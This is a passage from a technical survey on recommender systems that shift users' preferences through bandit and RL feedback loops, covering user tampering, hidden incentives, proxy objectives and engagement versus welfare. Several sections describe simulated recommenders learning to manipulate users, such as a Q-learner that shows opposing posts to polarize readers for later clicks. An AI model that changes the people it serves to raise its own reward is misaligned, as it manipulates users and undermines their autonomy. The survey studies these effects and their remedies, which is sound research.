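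However, a perfectly accurate model doesn't produce the fastest drift. Suppose the system has one slot, and the user's interest in chess starts at 0.9 with δ = 0.002, while their interest in true crime starts at 0.6 with δ = 0.009. The oracle shows chess from the start and will probably never show true crime. If we add some random error to its estimates, it occasionally shows true crime, and the user's interest in that grows faster and eventually overtakes their interest in chess. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern when they added errors of up to 10 units to the oracle over 20,000 steps. Drift was faster with a little noise than with none, then slowed as they added more.

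Exploration therefore slows drift by spreading exposure over more items, but it also finds the most strongly reinforcing items, which speeds up drift if the system then exploits them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a simulated platform tries a random item every five steps and otherwise shows the one with the best click rate so far. A successful trial can pull the whole population's opinion toward the new item, although it can also find an item that suits people better. The effect of exploration is more favourable in a simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues, where a feed that always matches the user's current opinion pushes people to the extremes, but occasionally showing something different prevents this steady drift.

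When the pool of items was fixed, a larger pool slowed Thompson sampling, UCB and random selection but sped up both oracles, which had more strongly reinforcing items to choose from. UCB slowed the most because it shows every new item once before repeating any, and its bonus for rarely shown items is so large that it shows each item in a pool of 10,000 only two or three times over 25,000 slots.

Jiang and colleagues then let the pool of items grow for 10,000 steps. Both oracles kept drifting at every growth rate. Random selection and UCB appeared to stop drifting when the pool grew with the square root of time, from 100 items to 600, though UCB still had a slight upward tilt. Thompson sampling stopped only when the pool gained five items per step, as many as the system showed. Square-root growth probably only delays the drift. By the end, each item had been shown about 83 times on average,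 and that average would keep rising, so no limit on showings per item could hold forever. With five new items per step, the system never has to repeat an item.

Real platforms constantly add new videos. In the model, watching one true-crime video can't make someone keener on true crime in general. If it does in reality, a thousand new true-crime videos won't help. Variety may be more useful than quantity. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) found that simulated users' opinions changed little when many different stances were available. With only three, most users moved toward the neutral one.

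### Conditions for a loop under noisy behaviour

Real users are inconsistent, but whether randomness breaks the feedback loop depends on the kind of randomness, as Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) show in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*. They define a feedback loop as the user's interests moving without limit from where they began. They use Jiang and colleagues' click model but draw δ between 0 and 0.01, so that every item reinforces itself.

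The first result concerns mood-like noise, which randomly raises or lowers the user's interest for a single step and averages zero. The loop still occurs however large this noise is. With noise of up to 10 units either way, a user whose underlying interest is 0.5 clicks 52.5% of the time instead of 62%. Interest still grows, but at about a fifth of the speed.

Their second result concerns restarts. At each step there is a probability q that the user loses interest, which returns to a fresh starting value or moves part of the way there, keeping a share s of its current level. Expected interest then stays below

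average δ × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1)

With an average δ of 0.005 and complete restarts every 100 steps on average, this limit is about 0.5. With restarts every 1,000 steps it is about 5, which corresponds to a click probability above 99%. Restarts always prevent unlimited growth, but if they are rare, interest can still become extreme.

Both proofs assume that the system eventually shows the same items at every step. In the simulations, Thompson sampling reached this state only after about 1,900 of 2,000 steps, and epsilon-greedy and random selection never reached it. Interest still grew under all of them, and restarts still kept it below the predicted limit. Khritankov and Pilkevich leave estimating the restart rate from real behaviour to future work.

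### Why regret becomes ambiguous

Researchers usually judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, the reward it misses compared with a benchmark such as always showing the best single item. An algorithm does well if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, because its average regret per step then shrinks toward zero.

Learning which clips get the most clicks is straightforward when interests are fixed. But suppose a user in a good mood clicks on 80% of sensational clips and 40% of calm ones. After a sensational clip, those rates fall to 32% and 16%, and after a calm clip they recover fully. The sensational clip is always twice as likely to get a click, so a standard bandit algorithm learns to show only sensational clips and gets clicks 32% of the time. Showing only calm clips would get clicks 40% of the time, and alternating the two would get them 48% of the time.

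Standard regret doesn't capture this because it keeps the user's actual moods fixed when calculating what another choice would have earned. In those moods, calm clips would have done even worse, so the algorithm has almost no regret. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) notes that an algorithm can reduce this kind of regret by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the algorithm's reward with what the alternative would have earned if the user had seen it from the start.

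No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret if a user's memory is unlimited. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment where one possible first choice ruins every later reward. An algorithm that makes this choice with probability p loses a fraction p of the total reward in expectation, and it can't learn to avoid the mistake in time. If rewards depend only on the last m steps, though, the algorithm can repeat each choice for a block much longer than m, so that the effects of earlier choices have worn off for most of the block. This gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) for a standard bandit.

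Policy regret solves the measurement problem but raises the question of which clicks we want, because it counts a click as a success even if the user clicked only because the system had changed their taste. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the best sequence for long-run clicks would favour items that the user already mildly likes and would like more with exposure. A bandit with low policy regret would therefore have to cause a lot of drift in the user's interests.

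### Three ways to redefine the problem

Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, generalise the mood example. The user has a hidden level of goodwill q between 0 and 1, and clicks on item i with probability rᵢq. Showing the item moves goodwill toward a level bᵢ at speed λ:

next q = (1 − λ)q + λbᵢ

Khosravi and colleagues measure regret against the best possible sequence of items and prove that the regret of standard algorithms can be proportional to T. Their algorithm repeatedly shows an item that restores goodwill, then shows another item once to measure its appeal when goodwill is high. With λ = 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.05, their bound allows about 50 showings of the restoring item before each measurement. The algorithm also repeats each item until goodwill settles, to measure the item's long-term effect. Its regret is of order T^(2/3)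 for intermediate values of λ. Other algorithms achieve about √T when goodwill barely changes or depends almost entirely on the last item.

They assume that the platform knows roughly how fast goodwill changes. The equation's form has some empirical support, because it matches how click rates changed in experiments where Google showed random groups of users different mixtures of ads. However, goodwill multiplies the appeal of every item equally, so the user's ranking of the items never changes. The model can therefore describe someone growing tired of a platform, but not someone coming to prefer horror to comedy.

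In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) allow the ranking to change. The platform shows a menu of several items and the user picks one. The probability of each pick depends on the user's past choices, with older choices counting for less. The platform can't force a choice, so it would be unfair to compare it with one where the user picks the best item every time. For example, if all items are always equally appealing and a menu contains three, no item can receive more than a third of the picks.

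One of their benchmarks includes only the mixtures of choices that a platform could bring about regardless of the user's past choices. Their algorithm for this benchmark has regret of order T^(3/4) when the user weighs all past choices equally, and higher regret when the user's memory is shorter. A second benchmark includes nearly every mixture. Their algorithm for it has regret of order T^(3/4) at best, and requires an item's appeal to stay roughly proportional to how often the user has picked it. This algorithm first evens out the user's history, then moves it step by step toward the most profitable mixture.

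The choice of benchmark therefore affects whether the platform benefits from steering the user. Meeting the first benchmark does not depend on giving the user a particular history, but the platform can do better against the second by creating one. Both results assume that the platform knows how quickly the user's memory fades. Agarwal and Brown also show that for short memories and general preferences, no algorithm can keep regret low even against the first benchmark within any practical number of steps.

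*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) models a platform that tries to change people's preferences. Some people prefer item 1 and others prefer item 2, and the platform wants as many as possible to prefer item 1. The population shifts toward the recommended item when someone likes the recommendation, and toward the other item when they dislike it.

The best way to get people to prefer one item can be to show them another. In one of their examples, people who prefer item 1 like it 70% of the time and item 2 only 10% of the time, while people who prefer item 2 like it 50% of the time and item 1 30% of the time. If the platform shows everyone item 1, half the population ends up preferring it. If it shows everyone item 2, 83% end up preferring item 1, because most recommendations of item 2 turn people against it. If it shows everyone the item they prefer, 63% end up preferring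 item 1.

Nadkarni and colleagues prove that a version of Thompson sampling has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the time horizon T. This regret compares the two policies one step at a time from the same population, so it leaves out the lasting effect of early mistakes. The model also assumes that the platform knows which item each user prefers. The example depends on disliked items pushing people toward the other item. If people ignored what they disliked, showing item 2 would not help item 1.

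### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work allows one item to affect a user's interest in many others. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, describe each item by a list of numbers u and the user's hidden preferences by another list x:

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + noise, reward = uₜ·Cxₜ + noise

The matrix A determines how quickly old preferences fade, B how items change preferences, and C how preferences turn into rewards. The algorithm shows random items for about T^(2/3) steps, estimates how each past exposure affects later rewards, and then commits to a planned sequence. Its regret is also of order T^(2/3). Finding the best sequence exactly is computationally intractable even if the platform knows all three matrices, so in practice the plan is approximate.

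*Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the regret to order √T. Its algorithm chooses items in blocks, adds a UCB-style bonus for uncertainty, and updates its estimates after each block instead of stopping after an initial phase. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find the best block exactly. In simulations, the algorithm earned more than the earlier method, and its advantage grew when the effects of past items faded slowly.

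Both results require A to be stable, so the effects of old exposures fade and unlimited drift is impossible. The best policy can still move the user to an extreme. In a one-dimensional case, let items range from −1 to 1, let the user start at 0, and let each item move the user 5% of the way toward itself. The reward is the item's position times the user's. The best plan is to show only items at 1 or only items at −1, and the user ends up at that end of the scale. Both plans earn the same reward, so the choice of end is arbitrary.

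### Checks to run on logs

A designer can start by measuring concentration, the share of each user's weekly recommendations that come from that user's five most-shown categories. With 100 categories shown equally often, this share is 5%, and under the concentrating algorithms in Jiang and colleagues' simulation it approaches 100%. The designer can also track how many of the top five categories stay the same from week to week. A rising share can result from a change in the user's taste, or only from the system learning a taste that hasn't changed.

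To separate the two, the platform can fill a small share of slots with items drawn at random from a fixed set of categories. The system didn't choose these items for their predicted appeal, so a lasting change in their click rates is better evidence that the user has changed. To show that recommendations caused the change, the platform still needs the earlier test, which gives randomly assigned groups different feeds and then the same menu.

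If some of those users get a fully random feed, the designer can also use Choi and colleagues' estimation method, which regresses each response on the current item combined with the items before it. The number of coefficients is the number of past steps times the square of the number of categories, so 20 steps and ten categories require 2,000. A few broad categories are therefore more practical than a detailed list.

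The platform should set up these random groups before launch. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) points out that designers often try to fix a harmful loop afterwards with data from the same loop. That data contains little information about items the system had stopped showing.

A feed might change people through what it shows or by getting them to look at more posts, so designers should compare groups both after equal time and after equal exposure. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulated users with language models and found that recommendations raised a polarization score of 0.64 by 0.05 to 0.12. But users with recommendations took only about 113 steps to see as many posts as the others saw in 200. The differences became smaller when the researchers compared the groups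 after equal numbers of posts.

Finally, the designer can test whether the ranking favours items that become more appealing with exposure, as the oracle's did. The random groups show how each category's click rate changes with repeated exposure, and the main logs show how quickly each category's share of the feed is growing. If the categories that gain appeal are also growing fastest, even among users who started with the same interest in them, the ranking is probably favouring items that shift users' interests.

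## What changes when the system plans ahead with reinforcement learning

A bandit algorithm can change a user's interests a lot, but it usually picks each item based on the immediate response it predicts. An RL policy also counts later responses, so it can get a higher total reward by showing something the user doesn't want now if that makes the user respond more afterwards.

Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post annoys them enough to raise their click rate on left-wing posts by a tenth of its current value. A system that considers only the next click shows them 30 left-wing posts and gets 12 clicks on average. A system that plans ahead could start with seven right-wing posts, which get an average of 0.7 clicks in total but raise the click rate on left-wing posts to 78%. If the other 23 posts are left-wing, it gets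 about 19 clicks on average.

A right-wing post can also be worth showing if its effect on the user is much smaller, and the effect needed shrinks as the system plans further ahead. One such post loses 0.3 clicks immediately. If it raises the later click rate by a fraction r, each of the other 29 posts gains 0.4r clicks, which more than makes up for the loss if r is above 2.6%. In a run of 300 posts, 0.25% would be enough. If the run has no fixed end but the system discounts rewards by 0.9 per step, as in the music feed of Matveev and colleagues, all later posts together count for as much as nine posts now, and r has to be above 8.3%.

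### From recommendation to preference to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, model a media feed as a Markov decision process, the standard formal description of RL problems. Like the music feed, it has a state S (the record of recent recommendations and responses), an action A, a reward R and a discount factor γ. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state after the system shows an item in a given state.

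The system looks for the policy with the highest expected value of Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

A record of a user's clicks leaves out the user's actual preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he saw his friends in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable θ for the user's preferences, which affect how the user responds to the next recommendation and can be changed by recommendations.

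A causal influence diagram draws these relations as a graph, with squares for decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for everything else and arrows for direct influence. Two paths lead from a recommendation to a reward:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

A recommendation can lead to reward along two paths. On the first, the system shows something the user likes and the user clicks, as the designers intended. On the second, the recommendation changes the user's preferences, which changes the response to the next recommendation. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when that variable lies on a path from a decision to a reward. For a myopic system, only the current reward, Rₜ, counts, and the path through the user's preferences, θ, doesn't reach it. A myopic system can still change the user, because the arrow from Aₜ to θₜ₊₁ remains, but it doesn't gain by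 doing so.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to define user tampering in two stages. Tampering is learnable if, at some step, the system can increase its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one state, its policy makes a different recommendation than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences.

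The second definition covers any policy that depends on users being changeable, which includes more than manipulation. A film service that learns to space out horror films because viewers tire of them would meet it. A myopic learner could too, because changing tastes alter the data it learns from. Someone still has to judge whether a particular policy does harm.

Kasirzadeh and Evans class user tampering as tampering with the environment rather than the reward, even though the user's clicks determine the score. In reward tampering, a system influences the rule that turns outcomes into rewards, for example by making each click count double. When a user's tastes change in a feed, each click is still worth the same, but the probability of getting one changes, and that probability is part of the transition function.

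The classification matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity doesn't affect the states the system observes. A recommender can't meet this condition because it observes clicks, which depend on users' taste. If engineers removed the clicks, the system would have nothing to learn from.

### What the simulated recommender learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard algorithm would find such a policy. Their simulated system shows a user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for each click. The table gives the five users' initial click probabilities.

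| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Each time a left-leaning user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-leaning users, and no click probability can exceed 0.75. The centrist user's click probabilities don't change. The system's state consists of six counts (the number of posts shown and the number clicked for each source), and it has no access to the click probabilities themselves.

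The algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from showing item a in state s. After each post it moves this estimate toward

reward + γ × (highest Q in the next state)

with γ = 0.999. A right-wing post earns little from a left-leaning user, but left-wing posts do better in the states that follow, so those states get higher estimates. The formula passes this value back to the right-wing post. The system can therefore learn to polarize people without any representation of politics or anger.

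Kasirzadeh and Evans ran the trained policy for 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With left-leaning users, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the episode, which revealed the user's leaning. It then showed mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing ones in the second half. Right-leaning users got the same pattern with left and right swapped, while the centrist user mostly got posts they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users the policy had not been trained on.

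A simple comparison policy earned similar rewards by showing random posts for ten steps and then repeating the source with the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that safer policies can do about as well, and they find it worrying that repeated training runs still converged on tampering. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, which polarize the user just as deliberate ones would. A policy that stayed with the user's own side after a shorter trial would be a better benchmark. The repeated convergence is unsurprising because this version of Q-learning is guaranteed to approach the best policy, so it mainly confirms that tampering increases reward in this model.

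### Whether opposing content polarizes people

The middle phase depends on the assumption that seeing opposing posts makes people favor their own side more strongly. If those posts had no effect on people's views, or made them more moderate, showing them would only lose clicks. If people grew to like whatever they saw, the system would probably show a left-leaning user left-wing posts from the start, much as a myopic system does.

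Kasirzadeh and Evans base the assumption partly on a field experiment, *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization* (Bail et al., 2018). Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to spend a month following a Twitter bot that shared messages from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, while the shift among Democrats was small and not statistically significant.

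Later experiments give the assumption less support. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets. News from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party and had no detectable effect on their political opinions. Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) paid liberals to read strongly conservative sites and conservatives to read strongly left-wing ones, and found little evidence of a backlash. Opposing content may polarize some people in some settings, but it doesn't seem to do so generally.

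However, these experiments mostly measured attitudes, while the simulation concerns clicks. An irritating post might make someone more likely to click on the next post they agree with, without changing their politics, and an RL system could exploit that too. A platform could test this by inserting opposing posts at random and comparing clicks on the posts that follow.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated recommenders that designers had deliberately rewarded for influencing users' politics. He writes that his thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now. The Q-learning result does not prove this either, but it shows that an ordinary algorithm will find a way to increase its reward by changing users if one exists.

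### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

Even a system meant to pursue only immediate reward can learn to change its users, depending on how engineers train it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in its own data. In a feed, the mix of users can change, or the same users can come to want different things. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can score better by driving away users who are hard to predict or by making the remaining users more predictable.

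Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Myopic training is one way to hide the incentive to change users. Krueger's team tested whether this incentive stays hidden when the training set-up changes.

In one of their "unit tests", a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs 0.5 points now and adds 1 point to the reward at the next step. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did. (Cooperation is the failure here, because it stands for changing users now to get better results later.)

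Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. When the learners are compared, one that always cooperates scores 0 and one that always defects scores −0.5, so the cooperator survives. Each learner still updates only on immediate reward, but the selection favours those whose earlier choices led to higher rewards later. In large populations, learners often ended up cooperating.

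Even without this selection, a Q-learning system with γ = 0 mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to be cooperating again when the rewards from earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited those rewards to the current choice.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners around several copies of the environment, so that when one learner gives up reward to cooperate, the next one to arrive gets the benefit. This brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection at every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

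Context swapping did much worse in a simulated news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users were programmed to become more interested in whatever the system showed them, and to visit more often if they liked their recommendations. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the most accurate replaced the least accurate. This selection improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training did, and it made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made nearly all the visits.

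Accuracy alone could explain some of this, because an accurate recommender shows the same topics more often, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal accuracy. Selection caused more drift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it.

Context swapping had no significant effect on this extra drift. All copies of the environment in the unit test follow the same simple rules, but the copies of the news feed start with identical users and then diverge, so a recommender that keeps moving between them serves users with different tastes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and they caused more drift than before.

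Ordinary product testing may have a similar effect to population-based training. If a company tries several myopic rankers on separate groups of users for a month and keeps the one with the best retention, it may select a ranker that changed its users in profitable ways. A handful of tests a month is much weaker selection than thousands of automated rounds, but these tests are run on real users.

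### Myopic training and path-specific objectives

Setting γ to zero is the simplest way to remove the incentive, but it gives up the benefits of planning, such as playing an unfamiliar song that leads to better listening later. A company can still select among models based on their long-term results, and drift can still occur as a side effect, as it did in the bandit simulations, which involved no planning.

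Farquhar and colleagues try to keep the planning and remove only the incentive to change the user. They call a user's preferences "delicate" because it is hard to say which preferences a person ought to have and easy to do harm by manipulating them. A path-specific objective values an action as if it had no effect on preferences, using the preferences the user would have had under some default in place of those the action would produce.

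For the left-leaning reader, the system would evaluate a right-wing post as if the click rate on left-wing posts stayed at 40%. Showing the post would then lose 0.3 clicks with no later gain, so the system would have no reason to show it. The system could still plan for later clicks in other ways, such as serving the user well so that they come back.

The default can be the user's preferences at the time of the decision, a rule for how preferences normally develop, or the preferences that a trusted policy would have led to. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the simulated news feed over 100 runs. Each reduced the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. As intended, the mix of users changed as quickly as before, because the researchers had allowed the system to try to influence loyalty.

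Drift continued more slowly, and even a completely random policy caused some. Removing an incentive is enough only if side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and consider it hard to prove. This simulation lacks it by design, because users become more interested in anything they see.

Using the method on a real feed would be harder. Designers would need a causal model of the user and a way to measure preferences. Beyond one step, experiments alone can't identify the effect along a chosen causal path, so designers would have to rely on a simulator or further assumptions. Deciding which parts of a person's mind are delicate is also a moral choice.

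Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system rewarded according to a fixed model of the user's tastes may keep showing little politics to someone who has become interested in it on their own. Farquhar and colleagues' version partly avoids this by starting each calculation from the user's current preferences. But those preferences include any changes the system has already caused, so slow drift can still accumulate.

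### How far ahead deployed feeds plan

De Pasquale and colleagues think that few platforms use RL, and *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, also calls web-scale deployment scarce. But *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from Kuaishou, says that RL has been widely applied. These accounts differ partly because "RL" covers systems with very different horizons.

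Kuaishou's OneRec is among the largest recommenders trained with reinforcement learning (RL). According to *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), it handled about a quarter of requests in the company's main short-video feeds, which have 400 million daily users. During RL training, OneRec generates 512 videos for a user, a second model scores each by the predicted response to that video alone, and the updates shift OneRec toward the high-scoring videos. Because each score covers a single recommendation, RL rewards OneRec no more than an ordinary ranker for giving up a click now to get more clicks later.

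YouTube's RL recommender came earlier, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case. It controlled only which videos, from a catalogue of about a million, entered the ranking stage. YouTube judged it by watch time.

RecoMind, which plans over a whole session, increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% in a live test on a video streaming platform. Ben Ayed and colleagues trained the policy on a simulator built from an existing model that predicts immediate responses. The simulator fixes the user's interest profile at the start of the session and then updates only the list of recent items and responses. Because the profile does not change, the policy could learn to exploit a passing mood but not a lasting change in taste.

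Other systems plan further ahead. *xMTF* (2025) describes a deployed RL system that replaced an earlier RL model. It combines predictions of likes, comments and viewing into one ranking score, with the aim of increasing daily watch time. Li and colleagues go further by treating each pair of a user and a creator as a relationship that can progress from clicks to follows to paid gifts. Their policy adjusts the creator's ranking score to increase the total of these responses over all future encounters. Live tests showed higher user satisfaction and profits. This system is partly intended to change users' preferences by making them more attached to creators.

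A platform can also reward long-term effects without using RL. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that the industry commonly trains models to predict brief engagement, but it describes work at Spotify that started from an RL model and simplified it. One part of the simplified model predicts whether a listener will try an item, and another predicts how strong a listening habit will follow over the coming months. At Pinterest, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) combines several signals of long-term value into rewards, as a complement to RL and bandit methods.

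Knowing that a feed uses RL therefore tells us little about whether it could gain by changing its users. It matters more whether the score for one item includes the user's later responses to other items. OneRec's score doesn't include them. A simple model that predicts whether a post will bring someone back next week does, and it will favour posts that change people's tastes if those changes bring them back.

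## Checking what the engagement objective rewards

A feed can fill with extreme items even if nobody's tastes change. A ranking formula selects the items with the highest scores, so if the score depends on anything besides the user's benefit, the top items will also be extreme in that other respect.

### An example with fixed tastes

Suppose each item in a large pool has a value to the user and a pull on their attention. Value is how much the user would want the item after thinking it over. Pull is how strongly features such as a shocking thumbnail make them stop and react, regardless of value. Both follow bell curves with a mean of zero, but value has a standard deviation of 1 and pull a standard deviation of 3. The system shows the top 1% of items by value plus pull.

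If ρ is the correlation between value and pull, the score has a variance of 1 + 9 + 6ρ, and its covariance with value is 1 + 3ρ. The top 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so

mean value of the items shown = 2.67 × (1 + 3ρ) / √(10 + 6ρ)

If value and pull are independent, this is 0.84, compared with 2.67 if the system ranked by value alone. If their correlation is −0.5, this falls to −0.50, which is worse than the zero expected from random selection.

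An item with one more unit of value has, on average, 3ρ more units of pull, so its score is higher by 1 + 3ρ. The threshold is the correlation at which this increase is zero, −1/3, where the ranking does no better than chance. In general, the threshold is minus the ratio of the standard deviation of value to that of pull. If pull varied ten times as much as value, a correlation below −0.1 would make the ranking harmful.

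In both cases the items shown have a pull about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If partisan anger attracts attention, the first ranking will be full of it even without a feedback loop. Stricter selection makes both results stronger, with mean values of 1.06 and −0.64 for the top 0.1%.

### Objectives that leave something out

In the bell-curve example, more selection never turns a helpful ranking into a harmful one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* how more optimisation can turn from helpful to harmful when an objective omits things people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes, people's utility increases with each of them, and a constraint limits how much of them is possible at once. The system optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

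Their first theorem shows that if the optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could get a higher score by lowering an omitted attribute further and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy.

They illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. A system whose proxy objective includes only revenue and engagement quality might first bring all four attributes to 5, raising the total to 20. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1,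 lower than at the start, although the proxy has risen throughout.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy can then bring utility below any chosen level. Diminishing returns can produce this result, because each extra unit of revenue eventually adds less utility than people lose from the attributes given up for it.

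The feed example doesn't show this unlimited loss because its constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. Real feeds may also break the theorem's assumption that lowering an omitted attribute always makes room for more of the others. If well-being falls so far that users leave, ad revenue falls too. The result applies best to harms that affect revenue late or not at all.

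Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult when nobody has a full list of them. The second is to keep updating the proxy so that it includes the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the example, those are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, after which the designer should change the objective or stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates keep improving utility if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough between reviews.

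### Users who stay longer than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that users can leave. The platform tries to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

Each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a considered side, system 2. After each item, system 1 carries on automatically with probability p, which the researchers call the content's moreishness. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave when system 1 isn't hooked. It remains interested after each item with probability q. While it is interested, items have an average value of v, and the time spent on each item would be worth W elsewhere. A user who opens the app then has, on average,

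items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The last term in each equation comes from items the user views after they would have liked to stop. If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away. The table gives four invented feeds with W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | v | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 14 | 1 |
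| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 1.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Padded | 0 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 20 | 4 |

The platform can't distinguish the second feed from the third by session length alone. If it keeps increasing moreishness, sessions grow to 15 items, at which point welfare is zero. Any further increase makes the user quit altogether, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available one, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer with less valuable items. A long series of instructional videos that could have been one short video meets the second condition. These conditions don't guarantee harm, because moreish content can also be more valuable. In one of their examples, engagement and welfare rise together at first and later diverge.

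Engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. If p is at most α and average values differ from some level v₀ by less than β, maximising engagement costs the user at most

2β × (items viewed on the best feed) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

If α and β are both 0.05, v₀ is 1.5 and the user views ten items, the limit is about 1.1. Differences in value account for 1.0 of this because they add up over the whole session.

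The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones and that the user can predict their own welfare accurately. But a new user may need time to learn that a feed isn't worth opening.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far engagement differs from what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

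The table shows the engagement-based feed's average difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | 0.75 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's or the other political side | 0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 |
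| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | 0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological selection. Political tweets seem to be past the threshold in the selection example, although this comparison uses recent tweets from followed accounts instead of a random selection from the whole pool.

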